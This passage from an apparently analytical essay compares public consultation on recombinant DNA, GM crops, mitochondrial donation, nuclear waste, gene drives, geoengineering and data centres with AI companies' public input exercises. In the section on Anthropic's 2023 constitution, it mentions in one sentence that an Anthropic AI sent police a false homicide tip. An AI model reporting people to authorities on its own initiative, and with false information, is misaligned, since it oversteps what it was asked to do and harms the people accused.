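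In March 2004 the government refused permission for GM beet and oilseed rape because the field trials had shown that growing them harmed farmland wildlife. It approved a GM maize with conditions, but its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks. The participants largely got the outcome they wanted, though apparently not because they had asked for it. The debate caused little or no delay, since the government was still waiting for the trial results when the debate ended.

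### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Defects in that DNA can cause blindness, heart failure and death. Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg, so the child inherits a tiny amount of DNA from a third person. British law prohibited the treatment, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose regulations allowing it. The UK government's *Innovative genetic treatment to prevent mitochondrial disease* describes the steps that followed.

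Ministers asked the HFEA, the regulator of British fertility clinics, to consult the public on the social and ethical effects of the treatment, and left the assessment of its safety to a panel of scientists. The consultation ran from June to December 2012. It combined workshops for recruited participants with open meetings in London and Manchester and a questionnaire that anyone could answer. This mix gave the regulator some protection against hearing only from people with strong opinions.

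Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations* records that the regulator reported "general support" for mitochondrial replacement, provided it was safe enough and properly regulated. Lisa Jardine, the regulator's chair, quoted in BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report*, said that people worried about safety trusted scientists and the regulator to know when the treatment was ready. The scientists found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but recommended more research and long-term monitoring of any children born through them.

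In June 2013 the UK government announced that it would draft regulations, citing both the public consultation and the scientists' advice. It consulted again on the draft in 2014, while the panel carried out a third review of the science. Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the House of Commons and 280 to 48 in the House of Lords. Ministers had received the power to propose them seven years earlier. Patients had to wait, but the public consultation took only about six months of those seven years, and the scientists were still studying safety for much of the rest.

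Separating ethics from safety kept the discussion manageable, but how much risk to accept is partly an ethical question. The participants trusted the experts to say when the treatment was "safe enough", and so left part of that question to them.

### Why some of the debates mattered more

Timing helps explain the difference. Harvard hadn't built its laboratory when Cambridge intervened, and British clinics could not yet legally offer mitochondrial donation. "GM Nation?" began after campaigners and companies had been arguing for years, so many participants had already taken sides. It also ended about three months before the government published the main results of the field trials, so participants had to debate without the evidence that eventually decided the matter.

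The Cambridge council and the British Parliament also each had to choose whether to allow a particular activity or keep it illegal, and the public's advice was directly relevant to that choice. The minister in charge of GM crops had decisions to make too, but she would base them on the field trials, a scientific review and an economic study as well as the debate, and nobody had said how much weight each would carry.

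Officials controlled the question most tightly in the debates that had the most influence. In Cambridge, the question was about public health in one city, so a resident who thought it wrong to mix the genes of different species could not make that argument count. "GM Nation?" gave people much more freedom. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* reports that they used it to express distrust of the government and multinational companies. This was useful to ministers, but it didn't help them decide whether to approve a particular maize. A narrow question makes it easier for officials to use the answer and to keep awkward subjects out.

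Another explanation is that authorities may simply follow public advice when it suits them. The Cambridge board and the participants in the mitochondrial consultation broadly agreed with the scientists who wanted to proceed, while most people in "GM Nation?" did not. Cambridge is partial evidence against this explanation, because the council stopped research before it knew what the board would say, and then imposed rules that leading scientists disliked. But none of the three cases shows what an authority would have done if a well-designed panel with a clear question had firmly said no. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of good design from the effect of agreement.

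### The difference with AI

In all three cases, some authority could stop the work. Cambridge could close a laboratory, and GM crops and mitochondrial donation both needed official permission, which officials could have withheld if the public objected. An American company doesn't need permission to train a frontier model. If a panel of Cambridge residents advised against training one today, the developer could carry on anyway, and these cases don't show whether it would follow the advice.

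Local power was limited even in the 1970s, as Gilbert's trip to Britain shows. But moving a risky experiment at least moved the immediate danger of an accident away from the people who had objected. A company that trained its AI model in another state, however, could still sell it to people in Cambridge, who would face much the same risk.

Cambridge's debate also dealt mainly with accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that people had "completely ignored" the possibility that someone would use the technique as a weapon. A debate about an AI model would have to consider deliberate misuse as well as accidents, because many of the harms people fear from AI involve misuse.

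Speed is also a difficulty. The Cambridge board needed about four months to reach a conclusion about one kind of laboratory, and several new frontier models might appear in that time. "GM Nation?" lasted six weeks, which its evaluators thought was too short. The minimum delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is also six weeks. A lay board could more realistically set standards for a whole class of models than examine each one. It would still need another body to enforce them, such as the regulator that the MONITOR Act would empower to approve or refuse a release.

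## Local consent to nuclear waste, gene drives, geoengineering and data centres

The city of Cambridge could regulate Harvard's laboratory because it was inside the city. Many other communities have a formal say over what others build or release on their land, and some have a veto. Several have used that power on projects whose effects extend far beyond the community.

### From information to consent

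The most developed treaty on public participation is the Aarhus Convention, adopted in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. Nearly all its parties are in Europe and Central Asia, and the United States is not a party. The convention covers environmental decisions and creates three kinds of rights. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The public may comment on plans for facilities such as power stations and waste sites while all the options are still open, and the authority must take "due account" of the comments and explain its decision. People can also go to court, or to another independent body, if an authority withholds information or breaks the rules on participation.

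The Aarhus Convention handles the boundary problem by including many people but giving them limited influence. The "public concerned" includes people whom a decision is likely to affect and groups that campaign for the environment, whatever their nationality. In 2017 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain hadn't given people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the planned Hinkley Point C nuclear plant and take part in the decision. Copenhagen's residents had no such right when Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water. But the convention entitled the Germans only to be heard, and Britain went ahead with Hinkley Point C.

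Free, prior and informed consent is a more demanding standard, which requires a community to agree to a project before it begins, without pressure and with full information. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, requires this consent before a government moves indigenous people off their land or stores hazardous materials on it. For most other projects, governments must consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether that gives indigenous people a veto. The declaration isn't binding by itself, so its force depends on national law and courts.

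In 2013 India's Supreme Court applied a similar idea under Indian law when it told village assemblies in the Niyamgiri hills to decide whether a planned bauxite mine would violate their religious and community rights. The state government, which wanted the mine, chose which villages would vote and picked 12 of the many in the hills. All 12 said no, and the environment ministry then refused permission.

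### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts favour burying it deep in stable rock. Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, met angry protests when it first looked for a site. SKB told visiting British advisers it had learned "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Managemen (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026). In 1992 every Swedish local authority was invited to help choose a site, according to NDA's *NWS employees visit nuclear waste facilities in Sweden during international learning trip*. Eight municipalities showed interest, and SKB surveyed their economies and social conditions as well as their rock.

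Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further studies in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. According to a Swedish government report published by the Riksdag, the country's parliament, the host municipality can veto a project before the government grants a licence. A national fund can also pay for the municipality's part in consultations, so it can hire its own advisers. The government may override a veto on nuclear waste in exceptional cases, but it never needed to in this case. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, and in 2020 the municipal council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7.

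SKB applied for its licences in 2011 and received them in January 2022. The municipality caused little of that delay. In 2018 the radiation safety authority recommended approval, but an environmental court wanted more evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. Construction began in January 2025, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction of Sweden's used fuel repository begins* puts the planned opening in the mid-2030s.

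Finland has gone further by giving the host municipality an absolute veto in law. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 in favour of a repository. The government granted the operating licence in October 2026, the world's first for a spent fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) adds that the safety regulator must still inspect the site before the operator, Posiva, can start. The repository will hold about 3,300 canisters, and filling it will take until the 2120s.

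The United States let a state object to a nuclear waste site but allowed Congress to override the objection. In 1987 Congress stopped the study of other sites and directed officials to examine only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The governor formally rejected the project in April 2002, and both houses had overridden him by July. Nevada continued to oppose it in the courts and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the country had spent about $15 billion on finding and studying a site. The United States still has no permanent place for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

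The contrast suggests that overriding local people can take longer than persuading them, but the cases differ in other ways. Östhammar and Eurajoki already had nuclear plants, which employed many residents and made the industry familiar. Nevada had none, and many of its people remembered the fallout from weapons tests. The Western Shoshone also claimed the mountain under an 1863 treaty. Nye County, where the mountain lies, was willing to host the repository, so the opposition was not purely local. Congress might have got its site if it had given the veto to the county instead of the state.

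### Gene drives in Burkina Faso

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. If they succeed, the mosquitoes will carry the change across borders, and nobody will be able to confine it to the villages that agreed to the release.

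In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, agreed on conditions for releasing organisms with engineered gene drives. Governments should consider a release only after the risks have been assessed and measures are in place to manage them. Where appropriate, they should also see that the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities is "sought or obtained". Some campaigners had wanted a moratorium, and the wording is a compromise. A government could argue that it had met the consent condition by asking, even if the community refused.

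Target Malaria, a research group funded largely by the Gates Foundation, began work in Burkina Faso in 2012. It planned to start with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive and move gradually to ones that did. Its staff asked individuals for consent to catch mosquitoes in their homes. A release affects everyone in a village, so for that they sought the agreement of the whole community. They held meetings, helped work out terms for genetics in the local language, Dioula, and agreed with residents on how the village would give its answer. In July 2019 they released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. These had no gene drive and could not establish a population.

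Critics doubted that the consent was free or informed. The campaign organization ETC Group made a film, *A Question of Consent*, in which people from the area complained that they had not been properly told or asked. Even with a careful version of Target Malaria's procedure, a villager who disagreed would still live among the mosquitoes, so community agreement is closer to a vote than to the consent a doctor needs from a patient.

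In August 2025, with approval from national regulators, the team released a second kind of mosquito, which fathers mostly sons and also has no gene drive. Within two weeks, after a campaign by civil society groups and many false claims on social media, Burkina Faso's military government stopped all of Target Malaria's work in the country and ordered its samples destroyed.

National governments overruled local opposition in Nevada and local consent in Burkina Faso. One argument for the decision in Burkina Faso is that a gene drive would eventually have affected the whole country and its neighbours, and a few villages couldn't consent for them. But the officials who stopped the work answered to soldiers who had taken power in a coup, so their decision is poor evidence of what the public wanted. Malaria kills roughly 16,000 people a year in Burkina Faso, most of them young children, who couldn't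 be consulted.

### Harvard's balloon

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to study solar geoengineering. The researchers wanted to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how the dust behaved. For June 2021 they planned only to test the balloon's equipment, without any dust, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden.

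A Harvard geoengineering project planned a balloon flight in Sweden that posed about the same local danger as any other research balloon. In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote a letter objecting to the flight. They complained that the organizers had arranged it without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers. They also argued that geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and would weaken the pressure to cut emissions. Harvard's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the Swedish public had been able to discuss it, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

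The researchers' defenders could fairly say that a harmless flight was stopped because of a dispute about something else. But the Saami Council had a reason to object early. If people may object only to steps that are dangerous in themselves, they may have to wait until the whole technology has been developed and governments are ready to use it. Critics of AI make the same complaint about asking the public only when a model is finished.

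The council's objection carried much more weight than the views of other affected groups because the balloon needed a launch site in Saami territory. The council had no greater right than anyone else to decide about the world's climate, and people in hotter countries, who might gain most from cooling, had no comparable way to support the experiment.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts 41, while Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47. On either count, the side that wanted limits won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an outside review and a hearing before large industrial projects are approved.

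Of Bonatesta's 41 measures, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents overturned four council decisions to rezone land for a data centre, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

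Lundry grouped the 47 measures by what they asked:

| Kind of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether to welcome data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
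| Financial condition on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

About 260,000 people voted on the data centre measures, and 73% of them chose restriction. These voters were not a cross-section of the country. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these places already had organized opponents. But an NBC exit poll cited by Lundry found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, which suggests that many other towns would have voted the same way. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of home, up from 28% in January.

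Most voters seem to have been thinking about local costs. In a national survey by TrueDot, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for that survey and would probably prefer people to be angry about bills than about AI, but other evidence supports its findings. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* describes Andy Masley's review of several polls, in which he also concluded that the opposition came from local environmental and economic harms. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up on almost every doorstep.

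People were also angry about how officials had decided. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who named the data centres themselves. Mahoney connects the votes to a long campaign by Black environmental groups, which want a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighbourhoods at all. So the results are good evidence that people want control over what companies build near them, but much weaker evidence of how fast they think AI should develop.

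### A few against the many

One objection to local vetoes is that they let a few people block something that would benefit many. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, reported by Lundry, found them evenly split, 40% to 40%, on data centres in the country as a whole. But 52% opposed them in New Jersey, and 65% opposed them in their own town. If every town voted this way, a country evenly divided on data centres would have nowhere to put them. The electorates can also be tiny. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, 627 people voted on a zoning rule that gave the township a say over a planned data centre, and it passed with 53%.

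Between January and March 2026, local opponents stopped or delayed 75 or more planned data centres, by a count from the monitoring group Data Center Watch cited in eNCA's *'I call it a bribe': Pennsylvania residents spurn $10,000 data centre checks* (2026). However, the delayed projects may still be built, and a developer that one town turns away can try another.

The main difference between a veto over a site and a veto over a project is that a project refused at one site can still go to another. If each of Sweden's 290 municipalities had only a 1% chance of accepting a nuclear repository, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 95%. A repository needs only one willing host, whereas a project that needed the consent of all humanity would fail at the first refusal. Data centres are harder to place than a single repository because companies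 want hundreds of them, but they still don't need every town to agree.

People can also refuse a project because its terms are bad. Oregon has passed a law that makes large data centres pay for their share of the electricity system. If other states did the same, some people who voted no because of their electricity bills might change their minds. In many places the local vote is the only one available. Julie Bolthouse, who works for a conservation group in Virginia, says in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that only a local government can really refuse a data centre.

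The benefits of data centres may be smaller than supporters claim. President Trump called the jobs and taxes "enormous", but PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* found that the centres create fewer local jobs than the industry suggests. Lost benefits are a much stronger objection to a veto over gene drives. A company can serve the same customers from a data centre in the next state, but a country that refused a working gene drive might also deprive its neighbours of the benefit.

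### Paying for consent

Paying local people who bear the burdens of a project that helps everyone else seems fair, but it may also be a way of paying them not to object. NorthPoint Development, which wants to build a data centre in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, has offered $10,000 to each of 4,500 households once the first building is in service. The money is part of a $165 million fund that would also pay for a police station and reduce rubbish fees.

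Residents who spoke to the news agency AFP called the offer a bribe. One said it was "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his house might lose in value. He and the first critic quoted live in a gated resort with two golf courses. One in six people in the township lives below the poverty line, and poorer residents may see the money differently. People across the valley in Sugarloaf Township don't qualify for the payment, though they face a new high-voltage line that will probably supply the data centre. A compensation scheme has to define who is affected, and a developer has a reason to keep that list short.

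National polling suggests that payments like this persuade fewer people than developers hope. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that most of the 2,500 registered voters it surveyed said they would refuse any one-time payment for a data centre nearby. Among those who would accept, the median price was about $10,000, the amount offered in Hazle. The survey's offer was hypothetical, though, and some who refused it might accept a real one.

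Offering money can reduce local support. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, surveyed people in Swiss communities that might have to host nuclear waste. Just over half said they would accept the site. When the interviewers added yearly compensation worth thousands of dollars a person, support fell to about a quarter. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced the sense of civic duty that had made people willing to accept the site.

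Payments don't always corrupt a community's decision. Before SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, chose between Östhammar and Oskarshamn, it agreed with both on a package worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the repository. Neither could make more money by being chosen, so the payment rewarded both for taking part. American law offered Nevada up to $20 million a year on condition that the state gave up its right to object, and Nevada never signed. These conditions matter more than the amounts. A payment is easier to defend when people keep all or most of it even if they say no.

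Poverty makes consent harder to judge. Someone living from one pay cheque to the next might accept $10,000 for a project she fears, which recalls Carens's warning about bargains with desperate people. But forbidding the payment wouldn't make her less poor, and might leave her with the data centre and no money. It would be better to set limits on noise, pollution and charges, which households couldn't waive in exchange for money, and to pay compensation as well.

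### When there is no site

A data centre's neighbours have bargaining power because the developer needs land, permits and power lines from them. The developer needs nothing comparable from most of the people affected by an AI model. The voters of Wilmington could reject a building, but their employers can still screen them with a model trained in Texas. Once a town has accepted a data centre, the owner can use its machines for medical research one month and for a dangerous frontier model the next.

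If enough towns refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and companies might train their models more slowly. The Saami Council similarly used a launch site to influence a worldwide question. But a ban on data centres affects hospital software as much as frontier training, and companies can build in other countries. It would also leave decisions about AI to people who happen to live near cheap land and electricity, most of whom are voting on other issues.

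The rights in the Aarhus Convention would transfer to AI more easily than a site veto, because people don't have to live near something to ask for information about it, comment on it or go to court over it. But they need a right they can use themselves, which Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish from a duty that an agency owes only to its superiors. They found the second kind in North Carolina's rules on notifying people about AI. The state plans to work on the missing protections in 2026 and 2027. Even if all of them became law, a benefits claimant could contest a decision that a model had influenced, but would have no power like Östhammar's to refuse a project before it began.

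## What public input to AI companies has changed

Östhammar's council could have refused the nuclear waste repository, and the company would normally have had to look elsewhere. AI companies have consulted far more people, but the companies set the terms. Since 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI have surveyed or interviewed more than 130,000 people, and Meta has held a deliberative forum on chatbots. The answers led to changes in a few rules about how models behave, but have had no known effect on whether Anthropic or OpenAI trained or released a model.

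| Exercise | People | Where they lived | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publicly drafted constitution, Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 | United States | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them |
| Collective alignment survey, OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Ranked a chatbot's possible answers |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 | United States | Answered a survey about AI |
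| Interviews with Claude users, Anthropic, 2025 | 80,508 | 159 countries | Told an AI interviewer what they hoped and feared |

### From one person's sentence to a model's rules

The 2023 exercise is the easiest to follow from start to finish because it ended with a trained model. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public input on technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

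A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organizers turned away people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter also excluded people who haven't heard of AI but may still be affected by it.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants added 1,127.

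One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the organizers reworded as "The AI should never sexually harass users" and kept. They deleted duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off the subject, which left 275 statements. The deletions included a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, since changing a chatbot's principles would not give it a way to report anything. Three years later an Anthropic AI sent police a false homicide tip. The organizers had a good reason to drop the proposal in 2023, but the public's view on it would be useful now.

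Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the organizers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723. The formula favours agreement across both groups over high overall support. For example, if the first group contains 80% of participants and the second 20%, a statement backed by 95% of the first group and 40% of the second has 84% support overall, but it scores only 0.38 and fails. A statement backed by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and passes, although its overall support is only two percentage points higher.

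This protects a minority from rules it rejects. It also left the public constitution with little on the questions that divided people most, so whoever trained the model still had to settle those. The organizers set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing document.

The organizers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between answers. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model judges which answers better fit written principles, and training then makes such answers more likely. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics,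 it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

Less bias is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model did what participants wanted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of that.

Anthropic kept its own constitution for the Claude models it sold, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise. That principle tells the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. This is the clearest case of a public suggestion reaching a widely used product.

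In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The company had asked outside experts for feedback, but it doesn't appear to have held a formal public comment period or repeated the 2023 vote. A commentary in Lawfare, a law and security publication, welcomed the document's apparent openness to public review but left unresolved whether outside reviewers would have "meaningful authority" to amend it.

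### Ranking answers for OpenAI

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for outside experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tested ways for groups to deliberate online about questions such as how a chatbot should present disputed views. OpenAI said at the outset that it didn't intend the results to be binding. In January 2024 it announced a team to build on the winners' work, so the grants mainly influenced how the company would later collect opinions. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and said these had informed some changes to the Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave.

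The next survey came that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants who could read English and lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot that OpenAI chose because people might disagree about the right reply. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices.

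To test whether the Spec matched these people's preferences, OpenAI gave it to GPT-5 Thinking and had the model rank the same answers. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. If it compares answers in pairs, random guessing would score 50%. The model had also learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI points out, so it might have agreed with people whatever the Spec required.

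OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' reasons. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Staff reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

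LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt requests for erotica or for political messages tailored to particular audiences. The company worried that tailored messages could be used for manipulation on a large scale. A million of them could distort an election, even though each one may look harmless.

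That is a good reason to overrule the participants, but they never had a chance to consider it in the survey. They judged one conversation at a time and weren't told what would happen if everyone made the same request. In a longer exercise, OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked them again. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so public input had the least chance of changing the rules that users can't override.

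### Hopes, fears and trust

Anthropic's largest exercise asked people about their hopes and concerns for AI, rather than about rules. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against what they valued. It adapted its follow-up questions to each person, and Claude sorted the answers into categories.

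The largest group of respondents, 19%, wanted to do better work, although many who first mentioned productivity turned out to want more time with their families. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and a loss of human autonomy (22%). About 15% raised concerns about governance, including weak democratic oversight, though none of the set questions mentioned governance, and 12% thought AI was too restricted.

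The study's participants came from 159 countries, but nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe. About 2,000, or 2.5%, lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15% of the world's people. Everyone interviewed was a Claude user, so a tenant rejected by screening software would have been included only if he had an account.

Anthropic responded with more research, including a study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing, and said the most common concerns were "updating our thinking". It didn't name any rule or release it had changed. The interviews have also been useful publicity. In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), company president Daniela Amodei quotes a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother and describes a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet*.

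A separate survey reached people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 43% for independent experts and 20% for the federal government, though 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI.

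The survey also asked people to choose three things that would best ensure AI served humanity. Legal liability for AI companies came first (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%), while 27% chose slowing AI down for safety. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were much less inclined to slow or stop it, so a survey limited to users would have understated public support for doing so.

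When Anthropic published the results, it pointed to its own recent policy proposals, which include letting the government block dangerous models. These fit what respondents wanted, but the company called them only "relevant" to the findings and didn't say the survey had prompted them. The survey also doesn't explain the training delay of November 2026, for which Amodei gave other reasons.

### The questions nobody asked

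None of these exercises asked people whether a company should train or release a particular model. The Public Record came closest by including slowing AI down in a list of options, but it didn't specify how long a delay would last or what people would give up for it.

Even if a model's test results are secret, a company could ask the public about standards for all its models, such as what evidence of safety it should have before a release, or whether it should wait for that evidence if a rival is about to overtake it. Both decisions affect the public more than a chatbot's tone does.

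OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "democratized access" as the best path forward and says that neither the benefits nor the control of AI should belong to a few people. The company wants more people to "access, understand, and help shape" the technology. In Seger and colleagues' terms, access is about use and control is about governance. In practice, OpenAI gives the public much less control than its principle suggests. Any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Members of the public may send comments, which OpenAI says have led to many changes, but they have no part in the approval.

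The latest revision, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, keeps that arrangement but reorganizes the rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. People who are neither developers nor users have no role in this order. One of the five values, care, does require models to attend to the circumstances of the people they affect, which may protect a job applicant from a careless decision but gives her no influence over the rules.

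In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. So public comments, whatever part they played in the revision, didn't lead to a fundamental change.

### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means consulting people to appear accountable without letting their views change the decision. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the main criticisms. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2022 that companies and researchers may take knowledge from communities without giving them any power in return. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A Claude user who spends half an hour explaining where the product fails is doing something close to participation as work, since her answers can help Anthropic improve a product it sells.

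Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued in the same year that AI development should centre on the people it affects most. For their international exercises, Anthropic invited its own users and OpenAI sought people with a wide range of backgrounds, so neither focused on the people most affected. A sample that mirrors a whole population will contain very few translators or data workers, however much they have at stake.

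Many academic projects have the same problem. Eric Corbett and colleagues placed recent ones on Arnstein's ladder and found that most only informed or consulted people. Other researchers found that participation usually came after the designers had made the main technical choices. The 2023 constitution would rank higher than most, because the votes determined much of what went into it, but Anthropic alone decided where to use it.

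Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that communities could realistically take part in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars. They concentrate on systems that schools, farms and other organizations build on top of such models, where local knowledge counts for more. This is sensible advice about design, but it doesn't rule out a public say in whether to train a model. People can advise on that decision without being able to pay for the training or carry it out, just as residents on Cambridge's review board could advise on Harvard's laboratory without being able to run it.

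*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary commercial practice. It first reviews 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including United Nations bodies, governments and campaign groups, to learn why they recommend involving stakeholders (people with an interest in a system). The aims were to shift power towards affected communities, reveal how a system would work in its social setting, anticipate risks, build understanding and trust, and let the public scrutinize developers. The study then reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them.

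In practice, the companies these people worked for consulted outsiders mainly to please customers and comply with the law. Commercial pressures discouraged broader consultation. Kallina and colleagues conclude that existing consultation contributes little to the goals in the guidance. Their sample can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic behaves, because 99 of the 130 participants came from a website that recruits paid research participants, and the rest from the researchers' online networks. But the finding fits the consultations described here. A company can use what it learns about which answers users prefer to sell its product, but it gets no such help from learning that they want it to stop training models.

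The companies have a respectable defence. No law required them to seek public input. They described their methods in detail and listed many of the weaknesses themselves, and Anthropic published a survey showing that hardly anyone trusted companies like it. OpenAI released its data so that others could check its work or draw different conclusions. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* team page that it uses what the team learns to change Claude's behaviour. A small change to a default setting may also matter a great deal when hundreds of millions of people use the product.

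The strongest argument against making the results binding is that a thousand people who read English have no authority to decide how a model treats everybody else. OpenAI would have been wrong to treat their rankings as a vote. But OpenAI chose the sample, so the sample's weaknesses can't justify leaving the decision with the company permanently. The 2023 constitution and the 2025 survey both led to changes, so calling them participation-washing is too harsh. The charge would be fair if either company cited them as evidence that the public helps decide how AI develops.

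### What real influence would take

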